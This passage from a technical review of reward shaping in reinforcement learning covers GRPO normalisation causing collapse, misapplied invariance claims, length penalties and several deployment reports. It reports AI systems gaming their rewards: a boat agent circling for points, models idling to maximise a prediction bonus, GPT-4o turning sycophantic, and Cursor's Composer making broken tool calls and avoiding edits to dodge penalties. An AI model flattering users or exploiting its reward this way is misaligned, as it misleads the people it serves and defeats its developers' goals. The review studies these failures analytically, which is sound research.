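The step scores in that experiment could add up to far more than the reward for a correct answer. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) studied a bonus that could not outweigh the main reward in this way. The main experiments used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. A model earned 10 points for finishing a task and none for failing.

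At each step, the model also predicted what it would observe next, such as its location and whether certain objects would be visible. A program compared the prediction with the actual observation and gave it a score Φ between 0 and 1. The model then earned

λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

with λ = 0.1. Over an episode these rewards add up to λ times the difference between the last score and the first, which is never more than 0.1.

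Wang points out that the theorem on potential-based shaping does not cover this bonus, despite the resemblance, because Φ scores the model's own predictions and so depends on the policy. The possible damage to the optimum is still very small, because two policies can differ by at most 0.2 in total bonus, which is worth 2 percentage points of success.

Under GRPO, however, the 4-billion-parameter model stopped solving tasks. Its success rate rose to 34% by training step 25, began to fall around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. The largest model reached zero at step 65 and the smallest at step 30. By the end, the models' predictions were perfect and every episode ran to the 50-step limit. When Wang replayed the smallest model, it stayed in a situation it could predict perfectly. It visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model, and repeated its previous action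 93% of the time.

A successful episode was worth about 10 points and one spent standing still at most 0.1, so the model had not found a better policy under the total reward. The problem came from GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

### Why a smaller weight did not help

Suppose every attempt in a group fails. All the attempts then have the same task reward C, and only the prediction rewards differ. Let dᵢ be the change in prediction score at step i, and let d̄ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of these changes over the group. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards:

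((C + λdᵢ) − (C + λd̄)) / λσ = (dᵢ − d̄)/σ

The weight λ cancels when the rewards are divided by their standard deviation. For example, when λ is 0.1, changes of −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2 give rewards of −0.02, 0, 0 and 0.02. Their standard deviation is 0.014, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. When λ is 0.01, the rewards and their standard deviation are both ten times smaller, so the advantages are the same.

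If one of four attempts succeeds, the standard deviation of the task rewards is 4.33, and a difference of 0.02 in the bonus changes an advantage by only about 0.005. The bonus therefore has a negligible effect in groups with a success but dominates in groups without one. Early in training, most groups on hard tasks have no success. Updates from these groups favour predictable situations, which makes success less likely and produces more groups without one.

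The software Wang used made the effect stronger. It pooled all the steps from a group's four attempts, up to 200 in total, and compared each step's reward with the rest of the pool. The division applied to single steps, so the bonuses could not cancel over an episode first. Even a fixed potential that met all the theorem's conditions could cause trouble, since its step-by-step changes also vary.

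The weight λ cancels out only while the prediction rewards vary much more than the penalties for invalid actions, which were 0.1 points each. Wang tested the cancellation by varying λ, and a tenfold reduction made no visible difference. With λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and final success rates were 1.0%, 0.0% and 1.0%.

Wang then changed parts of the method separately. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model, all with the same random seed, were:

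| Added reward | Change to GRPO | Last six checks during training | 140 test games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward | None | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward | Groups without a success dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward | No division by the standard deviation | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| None | No division by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Random reward that varies as much | None | 23.4% | – |

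Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the model did at least as well without the prediction reward, so that reward was harmless but not useful in that setting. The random reward tests whether any amplified signal does the same damage. It halved the success rate but never drove it to zero, presumably because the model could not learn to earn more of it.

The timing of a repair mattered too. Wang removed the division from one run 70 steps after its success rate first reached zero, but the model solved nothing in the next 50 steps because there were no successes to reinforce. Lowering λ to zero on a slow schedule also failed, because the decline began while λ was still about 0.068. A faster schedule, which finished while the model was still improving, avoided the collapse and ended at 40.1%.

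With the same bonus, success fell from 60.4% to 1.0% on the smaller version of WebShop, a simulated online shop. Removing the division by the group's standard deviation brought it back to 59.4%. Three algorithms that do not use this division, including PPO, avoided the collapse on ALFWorld. Wang also ran two of them without the bonus, and both did somewhat better.

### The placebo controls

Wang also trained the model directly on the correct predictions, using an extra supervised loss alongside GRPO, instead of rewarding good predictions. This raised success in the 140 test games from 42.9% to 68.6%. The natural explanation is that the model learned how its environment works.

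The controls contradict that explanation. Success was 81.4% when Wang shuffled the correct predictions so that they no longer matched the situations, and 87.1% when the targets were strings of random words. Extra passes over the same data with no added target gave 48.6%, so additional computation did not explain the gain either. The extra training on new text seems to have helped for reasons unrelated to its content. It was also risky with the larger 8-billion-parameter model, where two of three runs on correct predictions fell to zero success and the third reached 85.0%.

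These controls for the extra loss show how easily an experimenter could credit a useful-looking signal with a gain that random text also produces. Few studies of shaped rewards include a comparable test.

Wang, an independent researcher, is the paper's only author. The study comprises 74 training runs, a few of them unfinished, and Wang published digital fingerprints of the predictions before the corresponding runs finished. Wang reports that one prediction, that the largest model would collapse last, was wrong. All the main comparisons used one family of models with at most 8 billion parameters, about a quarter of the usual training budget and one software framework. Wang ran most variants only once, and healthy runs of the same variant differed by 4 to 17 points. Eleven runs fell from about 45% to zero, a drop well outside that range. The smaller differences, such as any slight harm from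 the bonus to the repaired version, are much less certain.

### Papers that invoke the invariance theorem

Several papers from 2026 cite Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem to support an added reward. The theorem's most troublesome condition is that the potential must be zero at the end of the episode.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a model to score the quality of reasoning, using pairs of solutions that both reach the right answer. They combine its score q, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a check of the answer. A wrong answer earns 0, and a right answer earns

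0.8 + 0.2q

They state that this preserves the set of optimal policies, but it can change the set. Suppose a model can answer every question correctly in two styles, with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.5. Both styles are optimal if only correctness counts, but they earn 0.98 and 0.90 under the combined reward, so only the first remains optimal. In the proof, the finished answer keeps its potential, so the bonuses add up to its quality score instead of a constant. The potential also depends on whether the final answer will be right, which an unfinished solution does not determine.

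Every right answer earns at least 0.8 and every wrong one earns 0, so an unlimited model that maximises the combined reward still answers correctly. A limited model may have to trade accuracy for quality. If it can be right 90% of the time with a quality of 0.5, or 86% of the time with a quality of 0.9, the more accurate policy has an expected reward of 0.81 and the less accurate one has 0.84.

The algebra from ALFWorld also applies here, because Zhang and colleagues use GRPO with division by the group's standard deviation. When every answer in a group is right, the weight of 0.2 cancels, and differences in quality become full-sized advantages. When every answer is wrong, all the rewards are zero, so the advantages are too. This makes the bonus much safer than Wang's, since it can dominate the advantages only on questions that the model already answers correctly.

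Compared with training on correctness alone, adding the bonus raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 32.5% to 35.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 44.0% to 46.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 20.4% to 24.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The bonus was meant to make the model prefer some correct solutions to others, which exact invariance would rule out.

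*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. The model answers before and after using this tool, and each answer scores +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The added reward is the second score minus the first, so it is 2 when the tool call corrects a wrong answer and 0 when it leaves the score unchanged.

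This bonus is an undiscounted change in potential, with the score as the potential. But it covers only the part of the episode around the tool call, so the total still depends on both answers. A model that works out the answer unaided earns no bonus, while one that is wrong before the call and right after it earns 2. The reward therefore gives the model some incentive to reason badly before using the tool. Feng and colleagues prove that writing the answer down early gains nothing, since it raises both scores equally, but their proof does not cover lowering the first score. Responses shortened from about 720 to 640 tokens during training, which suggests that the model did not often set up unnecessary calls to earn the bonus.

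Feng and colleagues call their use of the theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee". They note that GRPO normalises the bonus over a group and that the model's interim answers only approximate the value of a state. Average accuracy on five tests was 72.0% when the bonus was the difference between the two scores and 67.5% when it was their sum. The sum rewards a model for committing to an answer early, and training with it ended with a lower accuracy reward than ordinary GRPO.

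*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses feedback from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics, and Lean reports which of them contain errors. Every tactic in a successful proof gets a reward of 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error get one fixed reward, and the rest get another.

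Kim and Yun call this a "discrete approximation" of potential-based shaping, in which the potential is the probability that the proof so far can still succeed. The approximation is loose. Potential-based shaping bases the added reward on changes in that probability, whereas this method adds a reward for each valid tactic and never subtracts it later. It also scores each tactic by its own reward instead of the total reward that follows, and the theorem's cancellation occurs only in the total. Kim and Yun tried using totals but found that training became unstable.

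When every attempt at a theorem fails, any positive reward for valid tactics makes those tactics more likely, even if they don't lead to a proof. Lean does guarantee that the tactics are valid, which a learned process reward model cannot do. With 64 attempts per problem, the method raised one 7-billion-parameter model's solve rate on MiniF2F from 56.7% to 59.2%. On ProofNet, a harder set, the rate went from 19.1% to 19.0%.

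### Length penalties

Long answers cost more to generate, so developers often subtract a small amount from the reward for each token. This is a deliberate change to the optimum. Suppose a model can answer briefly or at length, with these results:

| | Tokens | Accuracy | Reward at 0.00005 per token | Reward at 0.0001 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answers | 200 | 70% | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Long answers | 2,000 | 85% | 0.75 | 0.65 |

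The larger penalty makes brief answers optimal and lowers accuracy by 15 points. Whether that is a mistake depends on the original objective. If the developer values the saved tokens more than the lost accuracy, the penalised reward better describes what the developer wants.

A potential-based reward cannot make this trade. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict, at each token, how much of an answer remains. Each remaining token adds the same negative reward, discounted so that the total stays between −1 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.999, the value is −0.18 when 200 tokens remain and −0.86 when 2,000 remain. It reaches zero when the answer ends, as the theorem requires.

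They suggest using this value as a potential for policy-invariant shaping, but leave reinforcement learning experiments to future work. The theorem applies if the length model stays fixed and the bonus uses the learner's discount factor, which can differ from the length model's. The total bonus is then the same for a brief answer and a long answer to the same prompt, so long answers keep their advantage of 0.15 in the example. Such a bonus might help a learner find out sooner which choices lead to long answers, but it doesn't make the optimal policy's answers any shorter.

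Direct penalties on length can also go wrong under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four correct answers have 900, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,100 tokens, their rewards differ only in the penalty, so the division cancels the penalty's size. The shortest answer gets an advantage of 1.41 whether the penalty per token is large or tiny. In a group of wrong answers, the same calculation favours the shortest, which teaches the model to give up quickly on hard questions. Penalising only correct answers avoids this, and leaving out the division makes the size of the penalty matter again.

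Length penalties are also a poor remedy for padding when each step earns a reward. Gao and colleagues padded a correct solution in several ways and found that the padded versions could still score higher than the original, even with a penalty for each step. A penalty of 0.25 would make an empty step that scores 0.15 lower the return, but repeating a good step that scores 0.95 would still add 0.70. A penalty large enough to prevent that would leave almost no reward for any good step.

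Averaging the step scores failed when the model's last sentence was repeated often enough. For example, three steps that score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 have an average of 0.80, and adding nine more copies of the last step raises the average to 0.875.

Developers can also shorten answers without changing the training reward. Zhang and colleagues used their length model to adjust the probability of each next token while an existing model wrote its answers. On grade-school math problems, with answers of about 200 tokens, the adjusted model answered about 63% correctly, compared with 6% when they cut answers off at a fixed limit.

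## Reports from deployed systems and surveys of practice

Companies that train large models rarely publish a comparison run without the added reward, so readers can seldom tell from their reports what that reward caused. A few reports describe the training signal in enough detail to judge how closely it connects to the result. Surveys instead report how often people write rewards that could go wrong.

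### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI used this score as the reward, assuming it would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

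OpenAI reports that a boat scored higher by circling than it could have by completing the course normally. Circling therefore earned more training reward than finishing, even though finishing better met the original objective. This is the pattern a wrong optimum produces, and it firmly links the behaviour to the reward.

It is less clear that the boat's case involved reward shaping. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, but in OpenAI's account the score was the whole reward, with no separate reward for finishing. If there had been one, OpenAI could have fixed the problem by dropping the target points or making them potential-based. Instead, somebody would first have to write down the original objective. The boat would circle in either case, so its behaviour alone can't show whether a bonus was harmful or the objective was wrong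 from the start.

### Thumbs-up ratings and a sycophantic update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes in the update, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

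OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal. For example, suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while each new signal gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If one new signal has 15% of the total weight, the honest reply still scores higher, 0.77 to 0.65. If three such signals together have 45%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.71.

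The evidence that the ratings themselves caused the sycophancy is weak. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI does not report a training run that left out only the ratings. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, but it did not describe such a test there either.

OpenAI's checks before release had a related weakness. Its trials with small groups of users measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, with good results. A trial that relies on the same kind of rating as the reward is unlikely to reveal flaws in that rating. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. If the ratings accurately measured what users liked at that moment, the mistake was to treat momentary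 approval as the goal.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a smaller oddity to a particular reward. Its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. The instructions for that personality asked for playful language, which could explain part of the difference.

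OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for outputs with the creature words. This is stronger evidence than in the sycophancy case, because it directly shows which outputs the reward scored higher. It doesn't show how much of the increase came from the reward, since OpenAI doesn't report a run that was identical except for leaving that reward out.

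Creature words also became more common during training in answers without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as in answers with them. The reward never applied to these ordinary answers, so it did not change which of them were best. A model that could learn each kind of answer separately would not have used more creature words in ordinary answers. But the same parameters produce both kinds, and OpenAI also reused model outputs as examples for supervised training, which can reinforce a habit. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data.

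### A coding model trained on its users

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on real users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

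Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the model would succeed 20% of the time. A real attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken call in effect earns zero. A broken call has the higher expected reward on any task where the chance of success is below 50%. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

Another part of the reward came from the code edits that the model made. Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Editing rates would have fallen steeply if the team hadn't noticed the decline and changed the reward to stabilise them. Both accounts describe a specific incentive and a specific fix, although comparing versions over time gives weaker evidence than two runs side by side, since other things can change between versions.

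The user-based reward still seems to have helped overall. In a comparison on live users, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

For a later model, the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. During training, the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal. Cursor sometimes added rewards in response to such habits. The report doesn't connect either habit to an existing reward. The length penalty may have caused the long comments, because it weights thinking tokens and tool-call tokens separately and might have penalized reasoning less in comments than in thinking tokens. This explanation is a guess, and testing it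 would require a training run with different weights.

Cursor also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, to avoid magnifying small differences as in the household-task experiments, but it gives no figures for its own runs.

### DeepSeek's choice of rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) explains why DeepSeek did not use learned step rewards to train its reasoning model. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned judge also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation. The team found process reward models good at ranking finished answers but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

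DeepSeek based these conclusions on experience, published no scores for the failed attempts, and added that such methods might still work. "Inevitably" is also a stronger claim than the controlled results with Clip and Delta support, although the small gains from those repairs support DeepSeek's point about the added computation.

DeepSeek could also do without step rewards because its large model already solved some problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained only with fixed rules that checked answers and their format, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. In earlier reinforcement learning experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters had made no meaningful progress on AIME. DeepSeek's choice is therefore weaker guidance for training small models, which may need other help to start improving.

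DeepSeek-AI used a learned reward for helpfulness on general questions. In one run, this reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. Because the reward was rising, slow learning can't explain the decline. But there is no matching run without the helpfulness reward to compare it with, and the reward was not designed to measure programming skill. DeepSeek-AI limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning.

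DeepSeek's model tended to mix languages, especially English and Chinese, in its reasoning, so the team added a language-consistency reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. They compared training with and without this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics results were comparable, but coding results were slightly worse with the reward, which the team accepted because people prefer reasoning they can read.

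The reward formula alone did not guarantee that any drop in accuracy would be small. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, raising the share of target-language words from 70% to 100% is worth as much as raising accuracy by 30 percentage points. DeepSeek's version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so when all 16 answers in a group are correct and properly formatted, language alone determines the update. The test on one small model is good evidence that the reward kept that model's language consistent, but weaker evidence of how the reward affected the full-sized model's accuracy.

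### When removing the added rewards caused the collapse

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a case in which the added rewards prevented a failure. The main reward was F1, which combines precision and recall. When the experimenters removed all the other reward terms, the model collapsed into making excessive tool calls, and they stopped the run at around step 600.

Adding the extra terms as a plain sum kept the model going, but its performance was worse or declined. The best version used a gate that linked the extra terms to correctness and adapted during training. A gate of constant strength did worse.

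The comparison is strong evidence that the extra terms mattered in this setting. It doesn't show that the optimum of the F1 reward was bad, since the excessive tool calls may have come from a failed search for that optimum. The collapsed run had no bonus, though someone who saw only that run might have blamed one.

### Rewards in driving research

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten in detail, usually by corresponding with the researchers. Their counts have different denominators because some questions could be answered for only some papers:

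| Finding | Papers |
|---|---|
| Clearly used reward shaping | 13 of 19 |
| Arguably used reward shaping | 2 more of 19 |
| Discussed a safety guarantee, among clearly shaped papers studied in detail | 0 of 8 |
| Preferred a crash halfway through the trip to staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| Designed the reward by trial and error, among those who described the process | 8 of 8 |

A safety guarantee here is an assurance that shaping will not harm learning, such as a proof that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The shaped rewards encouraged behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. This behaviour often helps, but a car sometimes needs to change lanes to avoid a pedestrian. Only one of the eight papers discussed an undesirable effect. Its cars did not take the best racing line, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

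The crash comparison adds up the rewards for two trips. Suppose a car gets 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre drive and loses 3 points for a crash. A car that crashes halfway scores 5 − 3 = 2, while a parked car scores 0, so crashing scores higher than staying parked. Raising the penalty to 15 reverses that order, since the crashed trip now scores 5 − 15 = −10. But a completed trip scores 10, which offsets one crashed trip, so driving scores as well as staying parked even with a collision every 15 kilometres.

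Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even crash rate for all nine rewards. Even the lowest was about 2,000 times their rough estimate of the rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

These preferences may not come from shaping. A collision penalty belongs in the original objective, and its weight here may be wrong, in which case potential-based shaping would preserve the wrong preference. Designers may also keep the penalty low because a high one can teach an unskilled agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves, so that training ends with the original objective.

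None of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail stated its true reward separately. Only three reported the learned policy's return, which a reader needs to tell a flawed reward from a failed search. Knox and colleagues also had to judge which reward terms counted as shaping. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little emphasis on reward design in driving research.

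### Thirty people designing a reward

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their latest reward. They then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students at US research universities, design rewards in one-hour sessions for a task with a known original objective.

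The task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it became thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The original objective was to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

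The available algorithms could learn directly from the original objective, but 97% of the participants shaped the reward anyway. Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward with value iteration, which calculates a nearly optimal policy when the environment is known, so a poor search could not explain a bad result. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the participant's reward did worse on the original objective in at least one layout of the grid.

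One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The optimal policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of the states looks sensible. If the food is nine steps away, the agent often gets thirsty before it can eat much and then loses a point for most steps on the way back. A trip to the food averages close to zero points per step, compared with up to 0.3 for staying at the water. Most participants (83%) rated how good each state was, as this one did, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

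Booth and colleagues also checked whether participants had fitted their rewards too closely to one algorithm. Of 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's discarded reward led to a total score of 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm, compared with 1,031 for the submitted one.

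A larger experiment without participants ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them met the original objective. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. Unlike the discount factor, the learning rate cannot move the optimum, yet the rankings at two learning rates had a correlation of only 0.11. All of this comes from one simple task, but it suggests that a reward that worked well in someone else's training run may not work with different settings.

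## Cases where training on a changed objective works better

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), the source of the hungry-and-thirsty grid that Booth and colleagues gave their participants, presents changed rewards more favourably. On such a grid, an agent ate more when its reward also penalised thirst, even though only eating counted towards the original objective. Theorems about preserved optima describe a learner that eventually finds the best policy, but real learners have limited time, data and foresight, and often stop well short of it. A reward with the wrong optimum can therefore lead to better behaviour than the original reward would.

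### The optimal-reward problem

Singh and colleagues treat the reward as a part of the agent that the designer can choose. An agent learns and acts with a reward r for its whole lifetime, producing a history h. A separate function F scores h on the original objective, for example by counting the steps on which the agent was not hungry. The optimal reward is the r with the highest expected score, E[F(h)], over the environments the agent may face. Because F covers the whole lifetime, slow learning lowers the score. If the original reward is among the candidates, the optimal reward's expected score is at least as high as the original's.

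They searched 3,240 rewards for a Q-learning agent with a lifetime of 75,000 steps, tuning the learning rate and the amount of exploration for each one. The best reward was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore loses an extra 0.04 per step if it is also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward had such a thirst penalty, but the useful range was narrow. Some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent ate too little, a mistake one of Booth and colleagues' participants made. The agent observes its location, hunger and thirst, so with unlimited time it could learn when to drink even if it were rewarded only for eating. The penalty probably helps it learn this sooner.

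In a second task, the agent had to open boxes to find food, but the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of its 20,000 steps. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions gave the agent reward for opening boxes, even empty ones. The agent learned to open them before there was any food, then ate at an almost constant rate as soon as food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating could not start learning until step 10,000.

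### Agents with limited foresight or memory

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the idea on agents with specific weaknesses. In their first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird sees the whole grid but plans only d steps ahead, and reaching a worm can take eight. If the worm is too far away to reach in d steps, every plan has a reward of zero, so the bird moves at random.

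The changed reward adds a weighted bonus for each action of

1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same state. Repeating an action immediately earns nothing, while repeating it after 20 steps earns 0.95, so the bird explores systematically instead of wandering. Sorg and colleagues tuned the weights separately for each planning depth and judged the result only by worms eaten. At intermediate depths the bonus helped greatly, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead. At a depth of eight or more, the bird already behaved optimally with the original reward, and no bonus could improve on that.

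In their second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it saw a worm only when standing on the same square, and it did not remember which corridors it had just checked. The average results over 200 runs were:

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Original reward | 0.0000086 | 2 |
| Tuned reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
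| Original objective, with a memory of places checked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

With the original reward, the bird did far worse than one moving at random. It probably kept returning to a place where it had once found a worm, because its model of the world could not represent that the place was now empty. The tuned reward put a weight of 0.989 on the bonus and only 0.147 on eating, yet with it the bird did about 65% as well as one with a suitable memory.

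In the same table, improving the agent helped more than changing its reward, which is the main objection to this argument. Sorg and colleagues also expect the benefit of a changed reward to disappear as the agent becomes less limited. But removing a limit can take a lot of resources. In another test, an agent had to swing a two-link arm above a line, using a value function that divided each dimension of the state into bins. Adding a bonus for the arm's height often helped more than using finer bins.

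Searching for a good reward also takes a lot of computation, because each candidate needs its own simulated lifetimes. Reusing a reward can reduce this computation. Sorg and colleagues tuned a reward that penalised visits to places where the agent's predictions were often wrong. They tuned it on a grid with a dark room, where the agent could not tell two squares apart, then used it unchanged on a different grid with a strong wind. There the agent got 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 using a reward tuned for the windy grid and 0.034 using the original reward. This result comes from one pair of similar toy environments, so it shows only that such transfer is possible.

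### The reward horizon

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain why shaping can save so much time. They define the reward horizon as, roughly, the number of decisions a learner must look ahead before it can reliably tell from the rewards which first action is best. In a predictable environment with four actions, a learner has 16 action sequences to compare if the horizon is 2, and more than a million if it is 10.

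Laud and DeJong give an algorithm that uses a short reward horizon. It tries every plan of that length from a state until it can identify the best first action, fixes that action, and moves on to the states that follow. The learning time grows exponentially with the reward horizon and depends on how many states a good policy visits, not on the total number of states.

Laud and DeJong then changed the horizon for an ordinary Q-learning agent learning to make a simulated two-legged machine walk, with about 30 actions per episode. All the shaped versions used the same bonus, but some gave it only every 5 or 15 actions, as the average of the last 5 or 15 values. The machine first averaged 11 metres after 1,400 episodes with a bonus at every action, 2,700 with one every 5 actions, 4,500 with one every 15, and 7,000 with none. They chose a bonus that had already worked well on this task, so the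 fivefold reduction in episodes is not typical of untested bonuses. The comparison between delays is still informative, because only the timing differed.

Reward shaping can shorten the reward horizon without changing the best policy. On the four-square track, for example, using the optimal values as potentials gives a horizon of one.

However, this helps only learners that respond to immediate rewards. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the expected gradient in score-function methods, and Gupta, Chandak and colleagues prove in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that it can make their updates noisier. Someone using such a method therefore has to choose between a bonus that might move the optimum and a different algorithm that estimates values as it learns.

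### Planning less far ahead

Discounting is probably the most common change of objective in reinforcement learning. If an agent can take 1 point now or 2 points after ten steps, waiting earns the higher total. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the 2 points are worth 1.20, so the agent still waits, but with γ = 0.9 they are worth 0.70, so it takes the 1 point.

The lower discount factor can still be the better choice when data are scarce. Suppose each of the ten steps carries a 10% risk of ending the episode, which the agent doesn't know. Waiting is worth only 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 points on average, so the agent should take the 1 point. If it tests each step once, it sees no failures 35% of the time. An agent that trusts these data and doesn't discount expects 2 points from waiting, so it waits. With γ = 0.9, it values waiting at 0.70 and takes the 1 point. Discounting has the same effect here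 as assuming a 10% risk at every step, which helps if that risk exists but does harm if the path is safe.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, describe how planning with a high discount factor γ can overfit when the model is estimated from little data. For a given reward function, they count the policies that could be optimal if the environment's transitions were unknown. With γ = 0 and no ties, the only such policy takes the highest immediate reward in every state. The count never falls as γ rises, and when γ is close to 1, almost any policy could be optimal. A planner with a high γ therefore chooses from a larger set of policies, and a small data set is more likely to make a bad one look good.

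They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from planning with γ instead of the true discount factor γ₀ is at most

R(γ₀ − γ)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAN/δ)/2n)

Here R is the largest reward per step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be optimal, and n is the number of samples for each action in each state. The first term comes from giving future rewards too little weight, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ₀. The second comes from inaccurate data, and it falls as γ gets smaller or n gets larger.

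If γ₀ is 0.99, planning with γ = 0.9 raises the first term from zero to 90R but cuts the factor in front of the square root from 20,000R to 200R. No policy can lose more than 100R in this setting, so the bound is far too loose for choosing γ, but it does explain why the best γ should rise with the amount of data.

Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 10 states, 2 actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The planner had data from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions. On average, the best planning discount was well below 0.99 for every amount of data, and it rose with more data. Cross-validation, which plans on one part of the data and tests the plan on the rest, came close to the best fixed discount at every sample size. On a larger planning problem, where the model was accurate but the planner could run only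 a limited number of simulations, an intermediate planning depth worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show what a lower discount does inside a learning algorithm. For methods that update value estimates one step at a time, using γ instead of γ₀ is equivalent to keeping γ₀, rescaling the rewards and the learning rate, and adding the penalty

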